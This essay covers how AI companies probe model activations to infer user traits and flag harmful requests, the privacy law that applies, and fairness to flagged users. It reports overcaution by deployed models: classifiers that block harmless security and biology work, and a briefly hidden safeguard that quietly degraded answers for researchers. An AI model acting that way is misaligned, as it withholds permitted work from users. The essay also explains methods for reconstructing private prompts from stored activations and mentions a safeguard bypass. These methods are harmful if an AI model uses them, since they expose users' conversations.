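A diagnostic can correctly report what a model has inferred about a user even when the inference is wrong. Much recent research tests only whether the report is correct. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a tool trained to answer questions about what a model had assumed about its user, such as employment or marital status. The researchers kept a training conversation only if the model's answers to several questions all fitted the same assumption. The training covered 78 traits, with gender and age held back for testing. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, report that a tool of this kind does better than asking the model directly. They built it to help protect users, since a model that takes a user to be paranoid may reinforce unfounded fears.

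*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) applies a related idea to about 27,000 real conversations. One copy of the model reads a conversation and estimates the user's traits. A second copy has to reproduce those estimates from a short list of numbers without seeing the conversation, so training compresses the estimates into that list. Linear probes then read 13 traits from the list, including continent, gender, education and how much the user trusts AI. The researchers can also edit the list to change the model's estimates of the user.

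The best-known attempt to check such readings against users' actual traits is a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. They trained probes to read age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an older open model, and showed users the results on a dashboard beside the chat. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, but the test conversations came from language models playing users with a given trait.

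*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested how much of that accuracy came from the wording alone by comparing it with the accuracy of a classifier that counts words and short runs of letters and uses no language model.

| Trait | Guessing the commonest answer | Probe on activations | Word and letter counts | Counts, trained on one model's role-play and tested on another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
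| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

Counting words did about as well as reading activations, because the role-players had written the trait into what they said. The last column of the table shows that some of the word counts' success came from the writing style of the model doing the role-play. Garg concludes that the published accuracies don't show whether the model has an internal picture of its user. A ban on reading activations would not have protected these users' privacy, since anyone with the text could have learned the same things.

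Real people's traits are harder to infer. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of 8,011 and 26,521 conversations from users who had reported their own traits. They asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to guess seven traits of the people in the smaller collection. It did better than always choosing the most common answer only for gender (58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). It did worse for age, education, marital status, ethnicity and religion.

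Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The probes generally beat guessing in some of the later layers, so the activations contain some information about the user, but the signal was weak. On the larger collection, the probes on Gemma mostly scored below 0.3 out of 1, with every group weighted equally.

The topic of a conversation predicted the models' behavior better than the user's traits did. When the researchers added a question about what salary to ask for, the average advice differed by at most $571 between any two groups, but the advice in two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. A probe presented as a detector of age or class may therefore mainly detect whether people are discussing job hunting or holidays.

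These results come from single conversations, many of them on set themes. An assistant that remembers months of chats has much more information, and people often state outright that they are pregnant or going to mosque. Low accuracy doesn't protect people either. If a company runs a weak religion probe on a million accounts, it creates many false records about religion, and those people have no reason to suspect that the records exist.

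Auditing for discrimination is one respectable reason to read these guesses. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, says an overseer should be able to tell whether a model treats users differently once it has inferred something about their identity. Answering that requires looking at the inference, but auditors can do so with volunteers who have reported their own traits, as Neplenbroek's team did. The answer will also be more reliable because the true traits are known. Such an audit gives no reason to label the rest of a company's customers, who, as *Language Models Model Us* points out, might prefer that models did not routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs.

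### Can activations be turned back into the prompt?

A company can't avoid all this by deleting the text of conversations and keeping only the activations, even though activations look like meaningless numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard language models almost certainly don't lose information as they process text, so two different prompts produce different activations, even if we look only at the last token.

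For any two prompts, the proof treats the distance between their final activations as a function of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. This function is very smooth (mathematicians call it real-analytic), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of landing in it. The researchers rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights for which the two prompts give different activations. Because training starts from random weights, the distance starts above zero. They then show that ordinary training steps do not move the weights into the thin set.

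The proof assumes perfectly precise numbers, but computers round. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions this limit, restates the proof, and extends it to the probabilities a model gives for its next token. Because of the rounding, Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for matching activations in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no matches. Rounding the weights more heavily did not produce any either.

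If each prompt produces unique activations, someone who has those activations can search for the prompt. They can search one token at a time instead of testing every possible prompt, because each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. Suppose that a model's vocabulary has just three tokens, "my", "test" and "results", and that someone has the two activations from a two-token prompt. They run the model on each token alone and find that only "my" reproduces the first activation. They then run "my my", "my test" and "my results", and find that the prompt was "my results" because it reproduces the second activation.

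Recovering a prompt one token at a time takes at most T × V trials, where T is the number of tokens in the prompt and V is the vocabulary size. Trying every possible prompt would take V^T. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the token-by-token search needs at most a million trials. Nikolaou's team reduced the number further by using the mismatch at each attempt to choose the next candidate. Their program recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly from GPT-2 Small, a very small model, in an average of 28 seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 50 prompts of ten tokens in about nine minutes each. At that rate per token, a 500-token prompt would take over seven hours on one graphics processor. That is slow for reading everyone's messages but fast enough for reading one person's.

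The program needs the model itself and the activations for every token at one layer. A developer has the model and can keep the activations. An outsider may have only the activations, a case that *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also covers. One of its examples is a safety auditor who secretly stores the activations a company lets them see. The paper's strongest attack, which uses the model's weights, recovered most of a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of an open Llama 3 model. It scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure of how well the recovered tokens matched the original.

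A second attack works without the weights by treating activations as a foreign language. The auditor trains a translation model on pairs of activations and texts made from their own data. The attack scored 81.6 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. Dong and colleagues tried four defences, including rounding the numbers and adding random noise, but none prevented the attack without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

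The less data is kept, the harder it is to recover the prompt. A single activation for the last token identifies the prompt in principle, but Nikolaou's team had no efficient way to work back from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of GPT-2, describes a similar problem for whole sets of activations, where there is one correct answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A probe's score is safe from this kind of attack. If the software rounds scores to two decimal places, there are only 101 possible values, and vast numbers of prompts share each one. Autoencoder descriptions are less safe because they sometimes quote sentences from the conversation word for word.

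Deleting a conversation while keeping its activations does not anonymise it. Nikolaou and colleagues call stored activations "the prompt in disguise". Deleting only the activations is not enough either, since a company that keeps the text and the model can replay the conversation and run new probes on it. A user who deletes a conversation is protected only if the company deletes both the text and the activations.

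### Are activations and scores personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers companies that serve people in the EU, wherever they are based. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't mention activations or probes, so what follows applies its general rules to a new kind of record.

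Activations that a developer stores under a user's account are almost certainly personal data, because they come from that person's messages and the developer knows whose they are. Nikolaou and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their proof, arguing that stored activations should carry the same obligations as the prompts they encode. They contrast this with the Hamburg data protection authority's 2024 view that a model's weights are not personal data. That view concerned what a model retains from training and did not address the activations it computes for each user.

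The argument that activations are personal data because the prompt can be recovered from them goes slightly too far. If someone with no account asks a model to sort a list of fruit, the list may be fully recoverable from the activations and still relate to nobody identifiable. A score computed from activations, such as the log entry "0.73, cyberattack", can't be turned back into text, but it is personal data if it is stored beside an account name. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's script are the candidate's personal data, because opinions and assessments about a person count. The log entry is a similar assessment. It counts even if it is wrong, in which case the person has a right to have it corrected.

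Whether someone can reconstruct a user's text from activations matters most when the activations leave the company. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU Court of Justice held that data with codes in place of names may be personal data for the company that can match the codes to people, but not for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. An auditor who receives activations without account names might rely on that ruling. But removing the account names makes little difference if the auditor can reconstruct a medical consultation in which the patient gave a name or an employer.

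In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One amendment would write into the definition of personal data that information is not personal for a company that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another company can. This would help outside auditors more than developers, who know which account belongs to whom. Another amendment would permit, under conditions, some processing of sensitive data that remain in an AI system despite efforts to keep them out. It would be a poor fit for a probe designed to find such data. Neither amendment is law until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so anyone applying the rules described here should check the proposal's status.

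### Sensitive inferences

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids using "special categories" of data unless a listed exception applies. These categories include health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, but not gender, age or income. So the stricter rule applies to a probe for religion but not to a probe for income, even though the two may be the same software with different labels.

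In Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. An ethics commission published parts of these declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data, even though a name is ordinary data, because a reader can often deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. The ruling makes it hard for a company to defend itself by saying that it only estimated someone's religion or sexual orientation and never collected it.

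Later judgments rule out two more ways to avoid the prohibition. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court said that it applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated the details that customers enter when ordering medicines from an online pharmacy as health data, even though there is only some probability that the medicine is for the customer. It is hard to distinguish those details from a health condition inferred with a score of 0.6.

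The limits of this are less clear. A good enough classifier could infer a health condition or ethnic origin from almost any long conversation. If that possibility were enough, every stored activation would be special-category data, as would most stored emails. Neplenbroek's results weaken the case for going that far, because the inferences tested were so poor. The case is much clearer when a company builds a probe for a protected trait and records the result, because the company has then made the inference itself. A natural language autoencoder falls between these cases, because its description may state a trait that nobody chose to look for.

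The exceptions are narrow. The most obvious is explicit consent. Another is for protecting someone's life, but it applies only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone typing to a chatbot usually can. Others depend on specific national or EU laws. A company that wants to detect suicidal users so it can help them can't assume that its good purpose makes the detection lawful.

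### Purpose and retention

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR affect what a company may do with readings. It must collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways (purpose limitation). It must limit the data to what those purposes require (data minimisation), and must not keep them in identifiable form for longer than those purposes require (storage limitation). The regulation sets no fixed period, so the company has to work one out for each kind of record and be able to justify it.

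The periods below are one reasonable way to apply the principles to a probe that looks for cyberattacks.

| Record | What someone could learn from it later | How long there is a reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for every token | Most or all of the text, and any trait a future probe can detect | Until the software has computed the score |
| Score below the threshold, with the account name | Little, but it can feed a profile | No reason; add it to an anonymous count |
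| Flag, with the text that raised it | What the person wrote and what the company suspected | Until a review and any appeal are over |
| Autoencoder description | The themes, some quotations and some invented details | No longer than the text it describes |
| Totals of flags and errors | How well the probe works | Indefinitely |

The strictest reading of these principles conflicts with good testing, which requires a developer to keep some conversations that raised no flag. The developer can resolve this by drawing a random sample, removing account names and personal details, having people label it and then deleting it. The need to test a probe doesn't justify archiving everyone's activations. Engineers will be tempted to keep an archive so they can try new probes on old traffic, but the regulation excludes open-ended purposes such as the possibility of wanting to look for something else one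 day.

The software that companies use can make restraint easier or harder. The Undercurrent library, for example, records the shape of an activation instead of its contents. By default, it also removes prompt text from logs it sends over the network, though Khatri does not describe the same default for logs written to a local file. The project's documentation, as Khatri summarises it, discourages covert surveillance and inferring sensitive personal traits. It also recommends that operators tell people what they monitor and keep the results only as long as they need them.

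This advice is sensible, and advice written specifically for probes is rare. But it is only advice, since the library's licence allows almost any use and Khatri describes nothing in the software that would stop an operator from loading a probe for sexual orientation.

### A suicide probe and an insurance price

Suppose a company trains a probe to detect suicidal intent so that its chatbot can show a helpline number. The company stores each score under the user's account. A year later, its advertising team notices that high scorers respond well to advertisements for sleep aids and loans, and an insurer offers to buy the scores to help price life insurance.

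Both reuses would clearly violate the GDPR. The score is an assessment of an identifiable person, and it concerns health. Under the regulation, a company must weigh, among other things, how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, how sensitive the data are and what the consequences for the person may be. Someone who received a helpline number had no reason to expect a higher insurance premium as a result. Even if the new purpose were compatible with the old one, the company would still need an exception for health data, and the only plausible one is explicit consent. That consent has to be freely given, so the company couldn't hide it in the terms of service or make it a condition of using the chatbot. An insurer that may lawfully ask about mental health can do so on an application form, where the applicant can see the question and answer it.

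The advertising team could instead leave the old scores alone and run the same probe on new conversations. That would avoid reusing stored data, but it would be a new use of health data, which needs its own justification and lacks one for the same reasons.

Reusing the helpline probe's scores for insurance is also a technical mistake. Suppose that 1 conversation in 1,000 shows real suicidal intent, and that the probe catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million conversations, it flags 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 8% of its flags are right. That works well for a helpline, since a wrong flag only means that someone sees a phone number they didn't need. But if an insurer charges more based on these flags, about eleven out of twelve people who pay more do so for a condition they don't have. Whoever set the threshold chose it for the helpline, and a buyer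 who sees only the score has no way of knowing that.

Reusing the scores is harder to judge when the company wants to stop showing alcohol and gambling advertisements to people at risk. This would mostly benefit users, and it is close to the original purpose. But the company would still be sorting its customers by mental health for its advertising system, and an advertiser might be able to work out who was excluded. A better design would store nothing and turn off all advertising for the rest of any flagged conversation. This would protect the same people when they need it, without creating a list that someone could later buy.

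### Is a score less intrusive than a reader?

Someone could accept all of this and still think that probes are good for privacy. Companies will look for people who want help with weapons or cyberattacks one way or another. Without probes, they would have employees read conversations, or have a second language model read all of them and comment on each. A probe computes one number about one property. If the software discards the activations, the probe leaves no record of other details, such as the name of the user's sister or the fact that the user is behind on the rent, so data minimisation itself seems to favour the probe.

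The flag rate in the earlier cyberattack example also supports this. The probe flags about 0.7% of exchanges, so if only those go to a second reader, the rest have no reader.

This argument is right about what a score contains, but it overlooks how easily scores can be produced. Reading conversations takes time, which has always limited how many a company could inspect and for how many reasons. Probes remove that limit, since running twenty takes little more compute than running one, and researchers already have training data for 80 traits. Stored scores also last, whereas an employee who reads a conversation will forget most of it by the following week. If a company keeps twenty scores for each conversation under an account name for a year, it will have a profile that nobody would have had time to compile by hand.

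A score can also be unfair to the user if it is kept without the conversation it came from. Someone writing a novel about a suicide may score 0.9. Anybody who read the conversation would quickly understand why, but a person who has only the score can't, and neither the writer nor the company can use the score to show that it is mistaken. Keeping the score and deleting the text protects the writer's privacy only if nobody ever acts on the score. If somebody might, the company should keep both until the matter is settled or delete both.

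## What may be done to someone whose conversation is flagged?

A flag has no effect on anyone until a company decides how to respond. The same score of 0.73 can lead to a line in a log, a refused request or, after several more steps, a report to the police. The more a response can hurt someone who did nothing wrong, the more evidence the company should have before acting.

The table lists the main responses, roughly from mildest to most severe. The last column is a proposal based on the error rates measured so far, and companies' actual rules differ from it in places.

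| Response | Cost to someone wrongly flagged | Evidence that should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Logged score | A record that someone may later count, read or demand | None about the person, but a stated purpose and a deletion date |
| Second automated check | A short delay at most | One score above a low threshold |
| Human review | A stranger reads the conversation | Two different kinds of check that agree |
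| Switch to a weaker model, with notice | A worse answer | Two checks, and sampling that shows how often they are wrong |
| Refusal | No answer | The same, with most sampled flags correct unless the possible harm is extreme |
| Suspended account | Lost work, sometimes for a whole organisation | A person has read the conversations and found a serious breach of the rules |
| Report to the police | Investigation, arrest, perhaps a lost job | A person has found a specific and credible threat in the words themselves |

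### Responses to a single request

A company may later disclose a logged score or act on it. OpenAI (2026) gives governments data about its users in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A company can also suspend an account that collects enough flags.

Some of Anthropic's models already have a second automated check. According to SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, the safety report for Claude Fable 5 describes a cascade that screens activations for signs of a cyberattack and leaves the final decision to a classifier. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a similar cascade for Claude Opus 5.

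Human review usually protects people from mistaken flags, because a reviewer can recognise that a flagged passage is from a novel or a homework question. But it also intrudes on their privacy, and someone who has told a chatbot about an affair may mind a stranger reading the conversation more than the chatbot refusing to answer. If a company read every conversation that a probe flagged, most of the messages it read would be from innocent people.

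Anthropic usually answers flagged requests to Fable 5, released in June 2026, with a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four subjects that trigger the switch: offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons, attempts to copy the model by collecting its outputs, and some tasks in building advanced AI. Opus 5 answers the biology requests, and Opus 4.8 the cybersecurity ones. The user sees a notice, and each reply is labeled with the model that wrote it. Users can switch back to Fable 5. They can also turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The same rules apply to Fable 5.1.

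An answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal for someone wrongly flagged, but it can still cost them money. If the biology, copying or AI-development check stops a request before Claude has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request, and it charges separately for the weaker model's answer. The company says charging this way disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are lowest in these categories.

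The checks also cover everything the model reads, including web pages, files and remembered details from earlier chats. A flag can therefore come from text that the user didn't write. Such a flag may justify switching models for one reply, but there is little reason to count it against the user's account.

OpenAI tried a broader version earlier in 2026. *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that sent suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. The restriction could apply to a whole account, and the user could lift it by joining a verification programme. OpenAI planned to check individual requests instead in most cases, so that a mistake would affect only one request. The company doesn't say whether the classifiers read activations or only text.

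### Suspension

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets out the rules for businesses that build on its models with the strongest hacking abilities. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access. If a business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the entire organisation. A customer who wants access back before the seven-day suspension ends has to contact support.

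Suppose the software firm behind the hospital's programming assistant uses such a model and has not set up identifiers. If the hospital administrator's security scripts raise enough flags, every customer of the firm could lose the assistant for a week, even though the others did nothing to cause the suspension. The firm may not know whose requests caused it.

Counting flags also magnifies differences between groups of users. OpenAI's page gives no numbers, so suppose a company suspends anyone who gets five flags in a week. Two people each send 100 harmless prompts a week. The probe wrongly flags 0.7% of prompts from the first, an ordinary programmer, and 6.71% of prompts from the second, who works in security. Both rates are from Google's tests. If each prompt has an independent chance of a false flag, the security worker has about an 81% chance of suspension each week, and the programmer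 has less than one chance in a thousand. The security worker's error rate is about ten times the programmer's, but their chance of suspension is more than a thousand times as high.

A person's prompts resemble one another, so in practice the flags would be less independent than this. Some security workers would get flags constantly and others hardly ever. Five flags on similar prompts may be the same mistake repeated, so a company should not treat them as five pieces of evidence. Someone should read the conversations before the company suspends anyone. If an attack seems to be under way, the company can suspend first but should review the conversations within hours.

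### Reports to the police

OpenAI contacts the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety*. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the weapon or the date. In 2025, the company disclosed deep in a long blog post that staff reviewed such conversations and might refer them to the police, and Al-Sibai reported that the public reacted angrily.

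A flagged conversation can lead to arrest and a criminal sentence. 凤凰网's *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that a financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's automated system flagged the conversations, staff reviewed them, and the company reported him to the FBI. Local detectives compared the conversations with text messages he had sent the woman, decided the threat was credible, and arrested him in May 2026. He spent two days in custody, and his employer dismissed him in June. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, adds that he had told ChatGPT he owned guns, which his lawyer later denied. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation.

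The text messages matter because they came from outside the chat, and the police could check them when OpenAI couldn't have. The case also shows how quickly a flagged person can be harmed. An innocent man would have suffered much the same harm from the arrest, the $100,000 bail and the dismissal.

*Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes another case, in which a woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI published the total of over 200 without a baseline. Regular reports are due from early 2027, and would be more useful if they included how many conversations staff had reviewed and how many referrals the police considered groundless.

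No published account of these cases shows that an internal diagnostic raised the first flag. If a company uses one to flag conversations, the reviewer should read the conversation before seeing the score, because a high score could make an ambiguous sentence look like a plan. The company should leave the score out of any report to the police, because an officer could easily misread it. But a strict standard for telling the police can leave a real threat unreported. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada, but did not alert the police.

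### Whose mistakes count for more

Each of these responses depends on a threshold, and the weights used to choose it determine which errors count most. Kramár and colleagues weighted the error rates by 50 for false flags on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions. They chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average.

With these weights, wrongly flagging one more ordinary prompt in a hundred is as bad as missing ten more attacks in a hundred or wrongly flagging 25 more security questions in a hundred. The researchers say ordinary prompts should almost never be flagged, "whereas occasionally classifying hard negatives as malicious is acceptable". Hard negatives are harmless prompts that look like attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach.

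The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.71% of short prompts of this kind, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. The team set the threshold using data that contained no harmless security questions. The low weight of 2 did not affect the threshold, because the team applied it only later, when comparing the finished probes.

An invented example shows how much such an omission can matter. Suppose that a team is choosing between two thresholds for the same probe.

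| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harmless security prompts wrongly flagged | 10% | 5% |
| Attacks missed | 6% | 12% |
| Weighted total with all three errors | 100 | 95 |
| Weighted total without the security prompts | 80 | 85 |

With all three errors included, the lower threshold scores 50 × 1 + 2 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100. The higher one scores 95, so the team chooses it. If the team has no data on harmless security prompts, the lower threshold scores 80 and the higher one 85, so the team chooses the lower one. The probe then mistakenly flags twice as many security workers as it would at the higher threshold, although nobody decided to treat them worse.

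Replacing the probe with a text monitor would not have helped users who were wrongly flagged for discussing security. In conversations of several turns that discussed security without ever becoming malicious, the probe wrongly flagged 11.48%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, wrongly flagged 19.67%.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic, by contrast, deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wider margin stops more attacks and makes it harder to find phrasings that get past the classifiers. Google and Anthropic may both have good reasons for their choices, since their models and the possible harms differ. But neither company could have measured how many blocked defenders are worth one stopped attacker.

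### Is it fair to defenders and researchers?

There is a reasonable case for accepting more mistaken flags on security questions than on recipes. Security questions look more like attacks, so any classifier will make more mistakes with them. A missed attack could also shut down a hospital, while most wrongly blocked requests delay someone by an hour.

But the people who lose that hour of work are the ones who protect everybody else. If the hospital administrator can't get the script that finds the security flaw, the flaw stays open, which puts patients at risk too. Meanwhile, the attacker may be able to use another model.

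According to Anthropic's June 2026 account, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. In the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless programming and debugging. By the company's own reasoning, programmers faced more false flags in return for very little extra protection.

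Biologists had a similar experience. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. People with biology questions therefore bore the burden of giving everyone else earlier access. An update in August cut the number of switches by about 85% in testing, and the new classifier still generally caught the dangerous material, but professional biologists remained blocked. Much of the original burden came from an unfinished classifier, and Anthropic could have avoided it by launching later.

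Anthropic has published unusually detailed categories for cybersecurity. Fable 5 should block ransomware and similar work outright. It should also block penetration testing, where professionals break into a system with its owner's permission, until the company has better ways to identify legitimate users. It blocks a large share of lower-risk work as part of the safety margin. Secure coding and debugging should go through, so any block there is a mistake, but such mistakes do seem to happen. The Context (2026) reports that Matt Suiche, a security expert, told TechCrunch that asking Fable to "write secure code" was enough to trigger a switch, and that the trigger seemed to be a keyword. From outside, a probe that reacts to the topic of a prompt would look the same as a keyword trigger.

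A higher error rate for security questions can be fair, but only if the company measures it, publishes it and gives the people affected an effective way to contest a flag. A better probe can't replace that process, because activations may not show who is asking or with whose permission, and those facts separate penetration testing from a crime.

### Verified access

Verified-access programmes supply the missing facts by having people prove who they are and what they do. The company then relaxes some of its safeguards for them. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals on paid plans. Red Team Access covers authorised break-ins and is for organisations only. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

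Individuals provide a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide a registration number and confirm security measures such as multi-factor login. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs, among other things, two testers with recognised certificates and a redacted report or client reference from the past year. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, but Red Team decisions were taking longer because of high demand.

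OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and OpenAI doesn't offer the programme in every region. Approved users in either programme still face some safeguards, which can block legitimate work.

Users' accounts of the programmes vary widely. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved within three hours. It suggests that approved applicants tend to have public work tied to a specific organisation. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher at a large company reports that Anthropic approved them instantly, but OpenAI turned them down even though they had passed its identity check. The researcher adds that OpenAI's support staff said they could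 not escalate the case.

Another forum thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026), describes a user who had Blue access for over a month and lost it because of a technical fault. OpenAI asked the user to verify again and then ruled them ineligible. On its help page, the company confirms that a technical issue led it to remove access from some accounts, apologises, and says that reapplying does not guarantee approval. A few stories like these show what can happen when either company makes a mistake, but not how often it happens. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it, so someone who applies because of an unexplained flag may be rejected without being told why.

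These programmes also leave people out. Students and hobbyists rarely have published work or client references, and people without a paid plan can't apply to either one. An earlier version of Anthropic's rules says that Anthropic also considers an organisation's legal environment and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. Competent defenders whose country counts against them may be unable to do anything about it.

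The hospital administrator has a different problem because the assistant belongs to the software firm. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers write their own prompts, so the firm can't get access on the hospital's behalf. The hospital could apply directly, but its approval would carry over only if the assistant supports linked accounts.

Finally, members give up some privacy. Anthropic normally requires them to accept data retention and human review of automated flags, though some organisations have exemptions. So the people whom the probe most often flags by mistake must prove their credentials and accept closer monitoring to get what others get by default. These requirements may be fair for help with breaking into systems, but they would be unfair for help with writing secure code.

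### The case for notice, reasons, review and appeal

Verification helps people before their conversations are flagged. Afterwards, they need to know about the flag and be able to challenge it if they think the company has made a mistake. The argument for this has five premises.

1. Some flags are wrong, and when harmful requests are rare, most of them may be.
2. The person flagged often has evidence that the company lacks, such as a client's permission to test a system.
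3. People can offer that evidence only if they know that something happened and roughly why.
4. The evidence makes a difference only if it reaches someone who can understand it and change the outcome.
5. A company that imposes a cost on people for everyone's safety owes them a reasonable chance to have mistakes corrected, and owes more as the cost rises.

The third premise supports giving the flagged person notice and reasons, and the fourth supports human review and appeal. Running the same probe on the same text again would produce the same score.

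The fifth premise, that users are owed more process as the consequences for them become more serious, is a moral one, and companies are most likely to object to it. It doesn't require a hearing for every refused prompt, which a large service couldn't provide. For a refusal or a switch, a notice with a general reason and a chance to rephrase may be enough. Fable 5 comes close to this, with a visible notice and a feedback button. Anthropic uses the feedback to improve its safeguards, but its help page describes no way to have an individual decision reversed. A suspended user should be told which rule and conversations are at issue, and should have access to a reviewer who wasn't involved in the first decision.

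The main objection to giving explanations is that they teach attackers. Fable 5 provided a test of this. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) pointed out that the model's safety report at launch described limits on its help with building advanced AI, which Anthropic would apply without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that researchers could then never know whether a weak answer was the model's best attempt.

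Anthropic reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement. Anthropic had originally reasoned that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be sturdier and takes longer to build, while a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives. The company concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff and that users should know what safeguards exist and why.

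This objection is serious because notice may require a wider margin and result in more people being wrongly flagged. There are three replies.

A company's explanation can give the category and the consequence but leave out the score and the words that raised it, which would help attackers most. Suppose the threshold for blocking is 0.7 and an attacker's prompt scores 0.73. An attacker who can see the score can change one word, watch the score fall to 0.71, keep that change and try another. If the message is only "blocked: cybersecurity", both versions look the same, and the attacker has to guess which change helped.

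Secrecy also hurts honest users more than attackers. A determined attacker can compare Fable's answer with another model's and notice a problem, but someone who trusts the answer won't check and may build on work that the company has deliberately made worse.

The last reply is that nobody outside the company can check a claim of "very few false positives" about a safeguard that users can't see. Complaints are one of the main ways a developer learns about its mistakes. Even when a safeguard is visible, complaints miss some mistakes, because many people will just rephrase and move on, but a hidden safeguard produces hardly any complaints.

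The objection is strongest for reports to the police. Telling a suspect in advance could endanger the person they have threatened, so the company should delay the notice until the danger has passed or the police agree. It should still give the notice eventually, so that anyone the police clear learns why they came.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

European law already contains part of this argument. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

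Article 22 probably doesn't cover most single refusals and switches, because losing one answer isn't significant enough. It could cover a suspension, especially if someone earns a living with the account. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber, which had deactivated drivers after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. A reviewer at an AI company who sees only "0.93, cyberattack" and clicks "confirm" would be in a similar position.

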